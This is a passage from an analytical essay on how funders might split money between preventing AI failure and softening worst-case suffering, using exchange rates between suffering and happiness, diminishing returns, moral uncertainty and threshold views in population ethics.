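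Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) are more hopeful in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They ask whether efforts to prevent human extinction do good on balance, and mostly consider causes other than AI. They argue mainly that our descendants will probably have values we would endorse on reflection and the technology to act on them. For people who care mainly about suffering, they add that another species might settle space and do worse if humans die out, and that human settlers might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

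DiGiovanni disputes nearly every step. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would outweigh any new suffering caused by humans would have been badly wrong because of factory farming, and digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than farm animals. Future people might also spread wild animals, or simulations of them, to other planets. A one-in-a-million chance of their doing so on a million Earth-sized planets adds as much expected suffering as one more Earth's worth of wildlife.

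Suppose human settlement of space would be bad on balance. Human survival could still be the lesser evil if a rival species might settle space after human extinction. If the probability of that is p, settlement by the rival species would have to be more than 1/p times as bad as human settlement. With a one in four chance, for example, it would have to be more than four times as bad. DiGiovanni sees no strong evidence that it would be, and thinks other settlers would in any case arrive much later and reach less of space.

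The hope of rescuing others rests on a rough estimate in which future agents spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on harmful ones. (This 40 is unrelated to Gloor's.) DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is at most ten, because many well-meaning people will want to spread life, which would also spread suffering. With the rest of the estimate unchanged, he finds that humans would then create more suffering than they relieve. Neither number is based on data, so a conclusion that depends on which one is used should carry little weight.

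DiGiovanni also suggests, very tentatively, that unaligned AI settlers would cause slightly less suffering than human ones. If so, the successes that alignment brings about would contain more suffering than the failures it removes, and c would be negative even without near misses. Gloor expects alignment to avert most of the suffering in an AI-controlled future, but both could be right because they make different comparisons. Gloor compares an indifferent AI with a compassionate one, while DiGiovanni compares it with the people who would actually be in charge. The sign of c then depends on how often an AI that does what its makers want will also care about suffering, and alignment research alone doesn't determine what its makers want.

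Gloor thinks people often overrate the argument that we should make sure future people exist because they will know more and can decide whether to settle space at all. If wise and careful altruists control the future, they will avoid most of the suffering anyway. The worst outcomes are likely to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge, when nobody can still make the choice not to settle space. He still gives the argument some weight, partly because later generations may discover considerations nobody has thought of.

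None of this argues for causing extinction or sabotaging alignment research. Gloor says that people who give priority to suffering should not increase extinction risks and should look for ways of reducing suffering that others can support. DiGiovanni warns that disruptive or violent action would discredit the cause and might make other catastrophes more likely. A funder whose k is above the point at which prevention does harm has reason to spend the money elsewhere.

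### How to add up the good and the bad

So far this report has measured the value of a future as H − kS, which rises steadily with happiness and falls steadily with suffering. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine what happens if there is a limit to how good a future can be. It then matters a great deal whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the limit.

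To see how much, suppose that x happy star systems are worth x/(x + 1). One is worth a half, and any number of them is worth less than 1. Miserable systems count against a future on the same scale, so k is 1. Now suppose a civilisation has a million systems, of which 10,000 are miserable and the rest happy.

| Method | Value, where 1 is the best possible |
|---|---|
| No limit: happy systems minus miserable ones, divided by a million | 0.98 |
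| Subtract first, then apply the limit | 0.999999 |
| Apply the limit to each, then subtract | 0.0001 |

On the last method, a single happy system with no misery anywhere is worth about 5,000 times as much as the whole civilisation, even though suffering gets no extra weight. The civilisation contains so much happiness and misery that the happiness adds nearly the maximum possible value and the misery subtracts nearly the maximum, so the two almost cancel out.

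Moorhouse and MacAskill find the last method more natural than subtracting first. Subtracting first makes a future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery worth nothing, and one more happy solar system could make it mostly great. But they doubt that a future's badness has any limit, since a terrible future can always get worse by getting bigger. If only happiness has a limit, and each miserable system subtracts 1, the civilisation above is worth about −9,999. The exchange rate then rises with the size of the future, as it does on Hurka's view, so no single k or c describes it.

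Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a limit on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that humanity can affect only a tiny part of its total value, and over such a small range the value rises in almost a straight line. H − kS would then be a good approximation. Only a limit on the difference that humanity makes would make the approximation inaccurate, and they see serious problems with such limits.

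They also offer a toy model of why great futures may be rare. In it, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one low score makes the whole product low. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If G had been set at the 99.9th percentile and successes turned out no better than average, G would be about 15 times too high. Correcting it would lower k* from 1,000 to about 65 at c = 0.

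One critic objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, since no factor can drop below 0. This is a serious omission for anyone deciding between prevention and softening. One factor can safely go negative, but if two could, they would multiply to a positive, and a future that was both miserable and unfree could score well. If one factor ranges from −0.1 to 1 instead, one future in 11 is worse than nothing. When the badness of those futures gets no extra weight (k = 1), the average falls only from 0.031 to 0.028. When it counts 100 times as much, the average is zero.

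## How the best split moves as the ratio changes

Suppose a single foundation with $10 million funds all work on AI risk and accepts a break-even ratio (k*) of 1,000. If every dollar achieves as much as the one before, the foundation should give everything to prevention when its exchange rate (k) is 999 and everything to softening when it is 1,001. In practice, later dollars usually achieve less because funders pick the best projects first. Once the best prevention projects are funded, softening may offer more, even if the foundation's k is well below 1,000.

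To find the best division, let x be the effort on prevention and y the effort on softening. Suppose that prevention secures A·x^r units of happiness and softening averts D·y^r units of suffering, where r lies between 0 and 1. Returns are constant at r = 1 and fall faster as r gets smaller. (This r is an exponent and has nothing to do with the count of severe failures used earlier.) With the cross-effect c at 0, the total value is

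A·x^r + k·D·y^r

One more unit of effort adds r·A·x^(r−1) in prevention, or r·k·D·y^(r−1) in softening. If one of these is larger, the foundation should move money towards it until the two are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

(y/x)^(1−r) = k·D/A

If prevention and softening receive equal amounts, the left side is 1, so the equation holds only when k equals A/D. That makes A/D the break-even ratio at equal spending, and the best division is

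y/x = (k/k*)^(1/(1−r))

With square-root returns, r is 1/2, so the exponent is 2. With logarithmic returns, where every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the two marginal gains are A/x and k·D/y, so the best y/x is k/k*, which is also what the formula gives at r = 0. As r approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, which brings back the all-or-nothing switch.

Softening's share of the budget when k* is 1,000:

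| Exchange rate (k) | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% |

When k is 100, the foundation should spend about $909,000 on softening if returns are logarithmic and about $99,000 if they follow a square root. Logarithmic returns diminish faster, so prevention loses its advantage at a lower level of spending.

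### How quickly returns fall

Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that logarithmic returns are a reasonable default for a field with many separate problems. A field might have ten problems that each take one researcher-year, ten that take ten and ten that take a hundred, with the hard ones no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest need 10 researcher-years for the first batch, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. Each batch does as much good as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

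He also tried a case in which researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, an extra unit of effort achieved about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. The difference corresponds roughly to an r of 0.14, which would lower softening's share at a k of 100 from 9% to about 6.5%.

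For evidence, Cotton-Barratt points to drug research, where the number of new approvals in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in new ones, although it is unclear how well a count of contributors measures progress.

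Softening is much newer than prevention, so the two may follow different curves, and then the best division also depends on the size of the budget. Suppose k* is 1,000 when each has received $10 million, prevention has logarithmic returns and softening has square-root returns. At a k of 100, softening should get 1% of a total of $10.1 million, 9% of $110 million and half of $2 billion. (The last figure is fanciful, because a field that had absorbed a billion dollars would no longer be new.)

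These smooth curves may not describe softening well. Cotton-Barratt assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, but softening has only a few candidate measures, and one good design for a backup goal might provide most of the achievable benefit. Most of the benefit would then arrive when researchers found that design, and spending before or after that point would add little. The curves also make the first dollar extremely productive, so the formula always gives softening some money. With a k of 1 and logarithmic returns, softening would get about $10,000 of the $10 million. That would pay a researcher for only a short time, so a share that small is better treated as zero.

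### The whole field and a single donor

The formula gives the ideal split for the whole field, but most donors control only a small part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with an online tool for dividing charitable budgets, suggests that a donor could work out that ideal split, compare it with the actual one and fund whatever falls short. A small gift hardly changes the overall split, so all of it should normally go to either prevention or softening.

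The donor also needs to know what spending a given k* assumes. In the formula, k* compares prevention and softening when they receive equal amounts. An estimate such as Christiano's, that softening is a tenth as effective, presumably describes the next dollar at current spending, when prevention already receives far more. For an estimate of that kind, the best division is

y/x = (current y/x) × (k/k*)^(1/(1−r))

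Suppose the field spends $100 on prevention for every dollar it spends on softening, and k* is 1,000 at that division. A donor with a k of 1,000 should then think the present division is right and has no reason to want half and half. One with a k of 100 should want $1,000 for prevention per dollar of softening if returns are logarithmic, and $10,000 if they follow a square root. This donor already thinks the field spends too much on softening, tiny as that spending is. (The remaining examples measure k* at equal spending.)

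Diminishing returns don't guarantee a balanced budget either. When users set the Rethink Priorities tool to maximise expected value, it often allocates everything to reducing existential risk, because they assume such large payoffs from it. Similarly, under logarithmic returns, prevention gets only 0.1% of the budget when k is a thousand times k*.

### Which errors change the answer

The effect of a tenfold error in k depends on how large k is. With logarithmic returns, raising k from 1,000 to 10,000 moves 41% of the budget, whereas raising it from 1 to 10 moves less than 1%.

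The harm from the error varies even more. With square-root returns, a foundation that uses an exchange rate of 10,000 when its true rate is 1,000 gives softening 99% of the money and achieves 23% less good than it could have. If its true rate is 1 and it uses 10, it loses about 0.004%. A tenfold overestimate does the most harm at a true rate of about 316, where the foundation loses 43%. With constant returns, it would lose 68% from that same mistake, because all the money would go to the wrong option. A funder whose exchange rate is far from k* can therefore stop refining that rate, provided that it trusts its estimate of k*.

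k* is hard to trust. The split depends only on k/k*, so when c is 0, a tenfold error in either the odds of severe failure or the relative effectiveness of softening has the same effect as a tenfold error in k. The table starts from k = 100 and k* = 1,000.

| Change | k/k* | Softening's share, logarithmic | Softening's share, square-root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| k ten times higher | 1 | 50% | 50% |
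| Severe failure ten times likelier | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Softening ten times as effective | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| All three together | 100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| All three ten times lower | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |

Models like this multiply uncertain estimates, so their results can vary widely. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival, how useful present work is for each case, and how much more work the later problem will eventually receive. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3 in favour of the early problem. The lowest answers multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153. He warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's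 might reverse the conclusion.

k* is more uncertain than k. If severe failure is 10 to 10,000 times less likely than AI failure, softening is a tenth to ten times as effective as prevention, and S is between a thousandth of G and all of it, k* could be anywhere from 1 to 100 million. The survey answers for k range only from about 1.5 to 800, a factor of about 500. The extremes behind k* are unlikely to all occur together, but most of the uncertainty about how to divide effort still comes from the forecasts rather than from how people weigh suffering against happiness.

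The cross-effect works differently, because a small change in it can remove k* altogether. If softening is a tenth as effective as prevention and returns are logarithmic, the best division becomes

y/x = k/(1,000 + 10·c·k)

The extra term is the suffering that prevention averts, or adds if c is negative. This term grows with k, so c matters most to people who give suffering the most weight.

| Cross-effect (c) | Softening's share at k = 100 | At k = 1,000 | At k = 10,000 | Limit as k rises |
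|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When c is 0.1, there is no break-even ratio, but with diminishing returns the foundation still gives softening 8.3% at a k of 100, barely less than when c is 0. A c of 0.1 matters more at high exchange rates, where it keeps softening's share from passing one half however large k becomes. When c is −0.1, someone with a k of 1,000 should give softening everything, because the negative c cancels all the good that prevention does by that person's weighting. The sign of a small c makes little difference to someone with a k of 100, but someone with a k of 10,000 needs to know it to settle the division.

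### Averaging over uncertain exchange rates

A funder may also be unsure about k. It might, for example, think k is equally likely to be 1 or a million. The obvious step is to average, and there are two ways to do so.

If a unit of happiness is always worth 1, a unit of suffering is worth either 1 or a million, so its average weight, and therefore k, is about 500,000. If a unit of suffering is always worth 1, a unit of happiness is worth either 1 or a millionth, so its average weight is about a half and k is about 2. With a k* of 1,000 and logarithmic returns, a funder with the same beliefs and values would give softening 99.8% of the budget using the first average and 0.2% using the second.

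Christiano's remedy, taking a ratio of expectations instead of an expectation of ratios, doesn't help here because averaging each outcome's value before dividing requires first choosing which unit to hold fixed.

The fullest discussion is Tomasik's essay *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, which compares such cases to an old puzzle. One of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever you pick, the other seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times your amount. You therefore seem to have a reason to swap, and then to swap back.

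Tomasik applies this to Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian counts 10 units of happiness in Jim's life and 1 of suffering. A weak negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one, so the two observers' values of k are 1 and 100. Someone who gives each view half their credence and fixes the value of happiness gets an average k of 50.5, which makes Jim's life worth 10 − 50.5 = −40.5. If they fix the value of suffering instead, the average k is about 2 and the life is worth about 4 in the new units. Jim's life therefore counts as worth living only when the value of suffering is fixed.

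When the uncertainty is purely factual, Tomasik thinks the puzzle has a solution. Suppose we measure pleasure by the firing of particular neurons, and one human's pleasure is known to be 1 unit. Two elephants together might have half a unit or 2 units, with equal probability. Their average is 1.25 units, so creating the elephants is the better choice. Compared with creating the human, it risks losing half a unit for an equal chance of gaining a whole one. The reverse calculation, which measures the human's pleasure in elephants, goes wrong because its unit, an elephant's pleasure, is a different size in each case.

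Two moral views have no shared unit of this kind. A person with a k of a million can write the value of a future as H − 1,000,000·S or as H/1,000,000 − S. Both expressions rank every choice in the same way, so neither is a more accurate record of what the person values. But if we add this view to that of someone with a k of 1, the sum depends on which expression we use. Multiplying the first expression by m before adding it to H − S gives a combined k of

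(1 + 1,000,000·m)/(1 + m)

The combined k is about 500,000 when m is 1, 1,000 when m is a thousandth, and about 2 when m is a millionth. Varying m can produce any exchange rate between 1 and a million, and neither view provides a basis for choosing m.

Part of the uncertainty about k may be factual. Someone may be sure how much a headache matters but unsure how intense the worst pain is by comparison. They can average over the possible intensities and put the result in S. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, a reply to Tomasik, defends a project that estimates how much the welfare of different animals matters. It accepts that some kinds of averaging are inappropriate but denies that the project relies on them. Separating out the factual part is only a partial solution for k. We know both happiness and suffering from our own lives, so experience gives us no reason to fix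 the value of one and let the other vary.

### Ways to settle on a split

One simple solution is to use the geometric mean of the candidate rates, which averages their logarithms. For rates of 1 and a million, this gives 1,000 whichever unit is held fixed. Ordinary averages lack this consistency, but it isn't evidence that 1,000 is the right answer, and the method fails if one of the candidate rates is infinite.

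Tomasik also considers the zero-one rule, which scales each view so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0. If the only choice is how to divide a budget with constant returns, a view with a k below 1,000 scores prevention 1 and softening 0, and a view with a k above 1,000 does the opposite. The whole budget then goes to the side with more credence, and the funder is indifferent if credence is equal. Only whether k is above or below k* matters under this rule, so a view with a k of 1,100, which barely favors softening, counts as much as one with a k of a million.

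Tomasik rejects the rule as a general method. He points out that under it, someone unsure whether to care about all animals or only about themselves would probably have to be selfish, because raising one's own welfare by a given fraction of its range is much easier than doing the same for every animal on Earth. He also cites William MacAskill's objection that some theories have no best or worst outcome to scale.

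He himself prefers a moral parliament, in which each view controls part of the resources and can bargain with the others. In its simplest form, each view gets a share of the budget equal to its credence, and that share is spent as the view recommends. The next table compares this split with the averages, again for rates of 1 and a million, a k* of 1,000 and logarithmic returns.

| Method | Softening's share if the million gets 50% credence | If it gets 10% credence |
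|---|---|---|
| Average with happiness fixed | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Average with suffering fixed | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 0.4% |
| Each view spends its own share | 50% | 10% |

The parliament needs no common unit, and an enormous weight on suffering isn't enough to give one view the whole budget. Raising the rate of a million to a billion would hardly change softening's share. This seems the most defensible of the four methods for a funder whose candidate rates lie far apart on both sides of k*.

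Rethink Priorities has built a tool for trying out such parliaments, and its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in 2026, uses a related approach with real donations. It divides the money among charitable funds using curves for diminishing returns and credences in 14 moral and empirical worldviews. A staff member explained that almost any weight on effects more than 500 years away gives work on global catastrophes a very large score. Because some of the worldviews give those effects no weight, the fund doesn't have to choose between ignoring the far future and letting it dominate. A very high k creates the same difficulty for anyone dividing money between prevention and softening.

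The split a parliament reaches depends on its rules. Suppose two views have equal credence and rates of 900 and a million, and a delegate for each controls half the money. If each delegate divides their half as though there were no other money, the first gives softening 47% and the second gives it 99.9%, for a total of about 74%. But if the first delegate expects the second to put almost all of their half into softening, the first will put their own half entirely into prevention, because softening will already have more than the 47% they want. The total then falls to about 50%. Bargaining could do better if the delegates had other issues to trade, because the first cares very little about this choice and might concede it in return for something else. If this split is the only issue, the first has nothing to ask for in return.

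The choice of method matters much less when all the plausible rates are well to one side of k*. If we give equal credence to a k of 1 and a k of 10, the two ordinary averages are 5.5 and about 1.8. Softening gets about 0.5% of the budget under the first average and about 0.2% under the second.

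## Whether any amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering

Averaging several exchange rates only makes sense if all of them are finite. Some people think the rate is infinite for the worst suffering, because no amount of happiness could make up for it. They disagree about which suffering this covers.

On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, so a world with a trillion blissful lives and one pinprick is worse than an empty world. The name comes from dictionaries, which list every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. On a threshold view, this is true only of suffering beyond some point.

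A threshold view also has to specify what the threshold measures. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) defines it by how bad a whole life is. On this version, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives come with it or how good they are. Other versions set the threshold at a certain intensity of pain or a total amount of suffering in the world.

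Setting the threshold by the world's total suffering is a poor choice, as Alexander shows in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*. If the total were just under the threshold and somebody trod on a Lego brick, the total would pass it, and no amount of joy, even for billions of people, could make up for that small pain. Whether a painful treat is worth having could also depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago or three galaxies away. The versions worth testing therefore set the threshold by how severe the suffering is. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists writers who have held roughly threshold views, from Edmund Gurney in 1887 to its own Magnus Vinding in 2020.

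### Adding up welfare without a number line

In 2025 the writer Aaron Bergman defended a threshold view from within utilitarianism. He made a logical claim, that utilitarians needn't believe happiness can outweigh every amount of suffering, and a substantive claim, that some suffering can't be outweighed by any amount of happiness. The logical claim could be true even if the substantive one is false.

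Bergman reduces utilitarianism to five premises: only consequences matter, welfare is the only consequence that matters, everyone's welfare counts equally, the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it, and the best world is the one with the largest sum. To conclude that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, one must also assume that welfare behaves like the real numbers, which have the Archimedean property. This means that for any two positive real numbers, enough copies of the smaller add up to more than the larger.

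We can add up suffering and happiness without assuming that enough happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. Suppose we describe each world by a pair (t, h), where t counts episodes of catastrophic suffering and h is the balance of everything else, good and bad. We add pairs one place at a time, so (1, 20) + (0, 30) = (1, 50). The world with the lower t is better, and we compare h only if t is the same in both.

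| World, from best to worst | Pair |
|---|---|
| Modest contentment | (0, 5) |
| Widespread mild misery | (0, −40) |
| A paradise with one catastrophic episode | (1, 1,000,000,000,000) |
| A greater paradise with two | (2, 1,000,000,000,000,000) |

This ranking is a threshold view. It treats everyone alike, adds up everyone's welfare and always prefers more of it, yet no increase in h can make up for one more unit of t. To get a lexical view, we would put all suffering in the first position and only happiness in the second.

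Bergman is right that a utilitarian can hold a threshold view without contradiction, as the pairs show, but the pairs don't give anyone a reason to hold it. One reader's objection that a theory which forbids such trades shouldn't be called utilitarian is a dispute about a word. In the model of prevention and softening, H − kS therefore contains an ethical assumption that doesn't follow from adding up welfare alone.

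### Continuity

A well-known theorem seems to rule the pairs out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, we can give every outcome a real number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
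- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity is the axiom that makes every trade finite. Let A be a year of bliss, B an ordinary year and C a year of torture. Suppose that Maria is indifferent between an ordinary year and a gamble that gives her torture with a chance of one in a million and bliss otherwise. If we score the ordinary year 0 and the blissful one 1, the gamble must also be worth 0:

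0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × C = 0

So C is −999,999, and about a million years of bliss would balance a year of torture. If she were indifferent at one in a billion instead, it would take about a billion years. Any chance above zero at which she is indifferent gives a finite number. The method fails to give a number only for someone who refuses the gamble at every chance above zero.

Bergman refuses the gamble at every probability. He once misunderstood the theorem himself, and he now answers it by rejecting continuity and keeping the other three axioms. His preferences remain coherent because they are still complete and transitive, so nobody can lead him through a series of trades that leaves him worse off by his own standards. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that weakening continuity gives utilities with several ranked components, like the pairs. The theorem therefore can't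 refute a threshold view, because continuity, which the theorem assumes, is false on that view. The theorem leaves open whether refusing the gamble is reasonable when the chance is one in a trillion.

### Seventy years of torture

Bergman supports the substantive claim with a thought experiment about a perfectly rational person who cares only about their own pleasure and pain and knows exactly what every experience feels like. This person will live through every life in the world. They can choose 70 years of the worst conceivable torture followed by as much bliss as they like, even until the heat death of the universe, or decline both. Bergman would decline. He imagines being asked afterwards, with all the pain behind him, whether it had been worth it, and he thinks he would call it a terrible mistake.

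The set-up has an advantage over a button that tortures one person to please another. The same person suffers and benefits, so a refusal can't come from a rule against using one person to benefit another.

But not all readers refused. One would accept "in a heartbeat", and another thought that a fully informed person ought to. Even a firm refusal doesn't show that no amount of happiness would be enough. Someone who refuses 70 years of torture in exchange for ten billion years of bliss shows only that they would require more than about 140 million years of bliss for each year of torture. To show that no amount would be enough, they would have to refuse every larger offer too, and 10^10 years and 10^100 years feel much the same to anyone trying to imagine them. The person in the thought experiment can tell these offers apart, but we have to guess that person's answer without being able to do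 so ourselves.

Bergman also relies on testimony. People with cluster headaches describe pain that makes them want to kill themselves, and one man compares it to a pencil pushed slowly into the eyeball. He had thought of jumping off a building, but he knew that the attacks would end and would stay away for years. Bergman warns against taking his decision to go on living as a sign that the rest of his life makes up for the pain, since nobody can interview the people who did kill themselves. Such reports are good evidence for a very high k, but we can't tell from them whether k is infinite, because a person in agony who says that nothing could be worth this hasn't considered offers of 10^100 years either.

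The length of the torture raises a different problem. If no amount of happiness can outweigh pain this intense, then none should be able to outweigh 70 minutes of it, or even a microsecond. Bergman was at first ready to accept this but then lost confidence. If happiness can instead outweigh each microsecond separately, a defender of the threshold has to explain why enough happiness can't outweigh all of the roughly two million billion microseconds in 70 years.

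Bergman thinks that the happiness needed to outweigh a pain grows without limit as the pain approaches the threshold beyond which no happiness can outweigh it, which makes the final step to infinity seem smaller. One critic drew the opposite lesson, arguing that someone could get the same practical advice without the theoretical problems by holding that it takes trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to outweigh a second of cluster headache.

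### Slightly milder, far more widespread

Much of that trouble comes from the sequence argument. Suppose there are 100 levels of pain, from torture at level 100 to something barely unpleasant at level 1. A thousand hours at level 99 seem worse than one hour at level 100, since the two levels feel almost the same. A thousand hours at level 98 likewise seem worse than one hour at level 99, and so on down. After 99 steps, one hour of torture turns out to be less bad than 10^297 hours of something barely unpleasant. Enough happiness can outweigh those hours, since each is worth bearing for some small pleasure, so it can outweigh the torture too.

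Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny transitivity, deny that happiness can outweigh even mild pains, or deny one of the steps. People with a lexical view deny that happiness can outweigh mild pains, which implies that a pinprick outweighs any amount of happiness. People with a threshold view accept that happiness can outweigh mild pains, so they normally have to deny a step, which puts a sharp break between two pains that are nearly alike.

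One of Bergman's readers shows how uncomfortable the break is. Compare these futures:

- 70 years of suffering beyond the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives.
- The same 70 years less one hour, followed by a trillion human lives and a trillion pig lives, all spent in suffering just below the threshold.

On the threshold view, the second future seems better, since it contains an hour less of the suffering that matters most. Alexander makes the same point with a mugger who threatens to cause one case of extreme suffering. The view implies that you should be willing to inflict slightly milder suffering on a million people to prevent it. If the mugger then asks for ten more victims, you should agree again, and there is no number at which you should stop.

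Bergman replies that suffering just below the threshold might not feel nearly the same as suffering just above it. If we start from 1 and subtract a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, the number keeps falling but never drops below a half. Suffering might likewise get milder at every step and never leave the extreme category. The reply works only because the steps shrink. If we lower a fire's heat one degree at a time, a finite number of equal steps takes a person from agony to comfort, so one of them has to cross the threshold.

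A single degree sometimes does seem to make a great difference. People can sit in 35°C water for a long time, but somewhere above 40°C it quickly becomes unbearable. The same reader points out, however, that the nerves that detect painful heat start firing around that temperature. If we measure the firing of those nerves instead of the temperature, the apparent jump may be a steady increase.

After these exchanges Bergman wrote that he had moved some way towards thinking his substantive claim was wrong. He thinks that if small physical changes near the threshold make only small differences to how the suffering feels, this "more or less disproves" the claim. He still thinks they might make a large difference, and his view depends on that possibility. Nobody has any evidence for it, and the gradual way nerves work counts somewhat against it.

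### Breaks without a sharp edge

The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz offer defenders a subtler option by distinguishing strong from weak superiority in value. Torture is strongly worse than a headache if any amount of torture, however small, is worse than any number of headaches. It is weakly worse if some large enough amount of torture is worse than any number of headaches. In a sequence of pains from worst to mildest, each pain might be at most weakly worse than the next, even though the first is strongly worse than the last.

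In the illustration below, the badness of N hours at level L is L × N/(N + 1), so the total at each level approaches L but never reaches it.

| Level of pain | 1 hour | 2 hours | 99 hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 99 | 100 |
| 99 | 49.5 | 66 | 98.01 | 99 |
| 50 | 25 | 33.3 | 49.5 | 50 |

Two hours at level 99 are worse than one hour at level 100, so there is no sharp break between these levels for a single hour. But 99 hours at level 100 are worse than any number of hours at level 99, and one hour at level 100 is worse than any number at level 50. The first step of the sequence argument holds, because total badness rises from 50 to about 98.9. The next step fails, because a million hours at level 98 total just under 98. If happiness also has a ceiling, and that ceiling is below 50, no amount of happiness can outweigh the hour of torture.

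Vinding has defended lexical views in this way, but the defence has a serious drawback. In the table, the first hour at level 100 adds 50 units of badness and the hundredth adds about 0.01. If each hour is suffered by a different person, the hundredth victim's torture hardly counts, only because 99 others have suffered the same. This contradicts Parfit's remark that extra suffering never becomes less bad, and most people who give priority to suffering would presumably agree with him.

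Knutsson examines the case where the threshold is vague, using a many-valued logic in which a claim can be partly true. Whether the sequence argument remains valid then depends on which version of transitivity one assumes. Vagueness may explain why nobody can identify the step that fails, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that enough small steps can lead from suffering that happiness can outweigh to suffering that no amount of happiness can.

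### Very small chances

Risk causes a different problem for threshold views. Someone who rejects continuity has to say what they would give up to avoid a tiny chance of catastrophic suffering. Bergman accepts that any reduction in that chance, however slight, matters more than any amount of happiness.

He arrives at it by scaling up. He reasons that a one-in-ten-billion chance of lifelong torture together with one certain blissful life is a good package only if one lifetime of torture together with ten billion blissful lives is also a good package. Because he rejects the larger package, he must reject the smaller one too. He admits that he is inclined to round such chances down to zero.

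A philosopher who commented on the essay followed this into an ice cream shop. Before asking whether chocolate or vanilla tastes nicer, one would have to work out which choice carries the smaller risk of extreme suffering for anyone. The two risks will almost never be exactly equal, so the taste will almost never matter. In the notation of pairs, h would play no part in any real decision. A threshold view is attractive because it lets happiness count in ordinary life, and under risk it loses that advantage over a lexical view. (Another reader suggested that if our probabilities are imprecise, the comparison of risks will often come out undecided, and happiness could then settle the choice.)

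The obvious way to avoid this problem, ignoring chances below some cutoff such as one in a million, can permit a series of risks that together make disaster likely. A person who takes a risk of one in two million on two million separate occasions has about a 63% chance of disaster, even though each risk falls below the cutoff. Mogensen notes that Michael Huemer argued that nobody can extend lexical theories to risk without absurdity, and that several philosophers have since tried to do so.

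Critics can also use small chances to rebuild the sequence argument so that it no longer matters how different two pains feel. The new sequence starts with the certainty of a pain that happiness can only just outweigh. Each step moves a millionth of the probability to a pain that happiness supposedly can't outweigh, and multiplies the happiness enormously. If every step is an improvement, a million steps lead to the certainty of the worse pain, with enough happiness to outweigh it. Bergman's suggestion about categorically different feelings doesn't help, so he has to deny that the steps are improvements. His position on tiny chances already commits him to that, so his view is consistent, but someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk for a vast benefit has been given no reason to agree with him.

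### Mogensen's proof

In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Mogensen derives a threshold view from premises that don't compare torture with happiness. He asks what we would have to give up to avoid that view.

One of Mogensen's premises, which concerns only bad lives, is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. The opposite view is that a large enough population with lives just short of worth living would be worse than ten billion people living long lives of unrelieved agony. The philosopher Tim Mulgan called this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many find it very hard to believe.

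His other main premise is that enough barely bad lives can outweigh any collection of good lives. In his view, no lives are so wonderful that they justify an unlimited number of lives not worth living.

He adds completeness and transitivity, this time for comparisons between populations. He also adds separability, which means that when we compare two changes to a population, the lives that are the same either way make no difference.

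The proof starts by supposing that one tortured life is no worse than a million barely bad lives. By separability, we could then replace tortured lives one at a time, each with a million barely bad lives, and no replacement would make the world better. After ten billion replacements, it would follow that ten billion tortured lives are no worse than 10^16 barely bad ones, which contradicts the premise about bad lives. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

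Any collection of good lives is outweighed by some number of barely bad lives. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives combined, so it also outweighs the good lives, however many there are.

The opening stage also shows why weak superiority can't help a defender who counts each life separately. If enough torture is worse than any amount of something milder, then so is one tortured life, and the sharp break returns.

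### Whether the conclusion is believable

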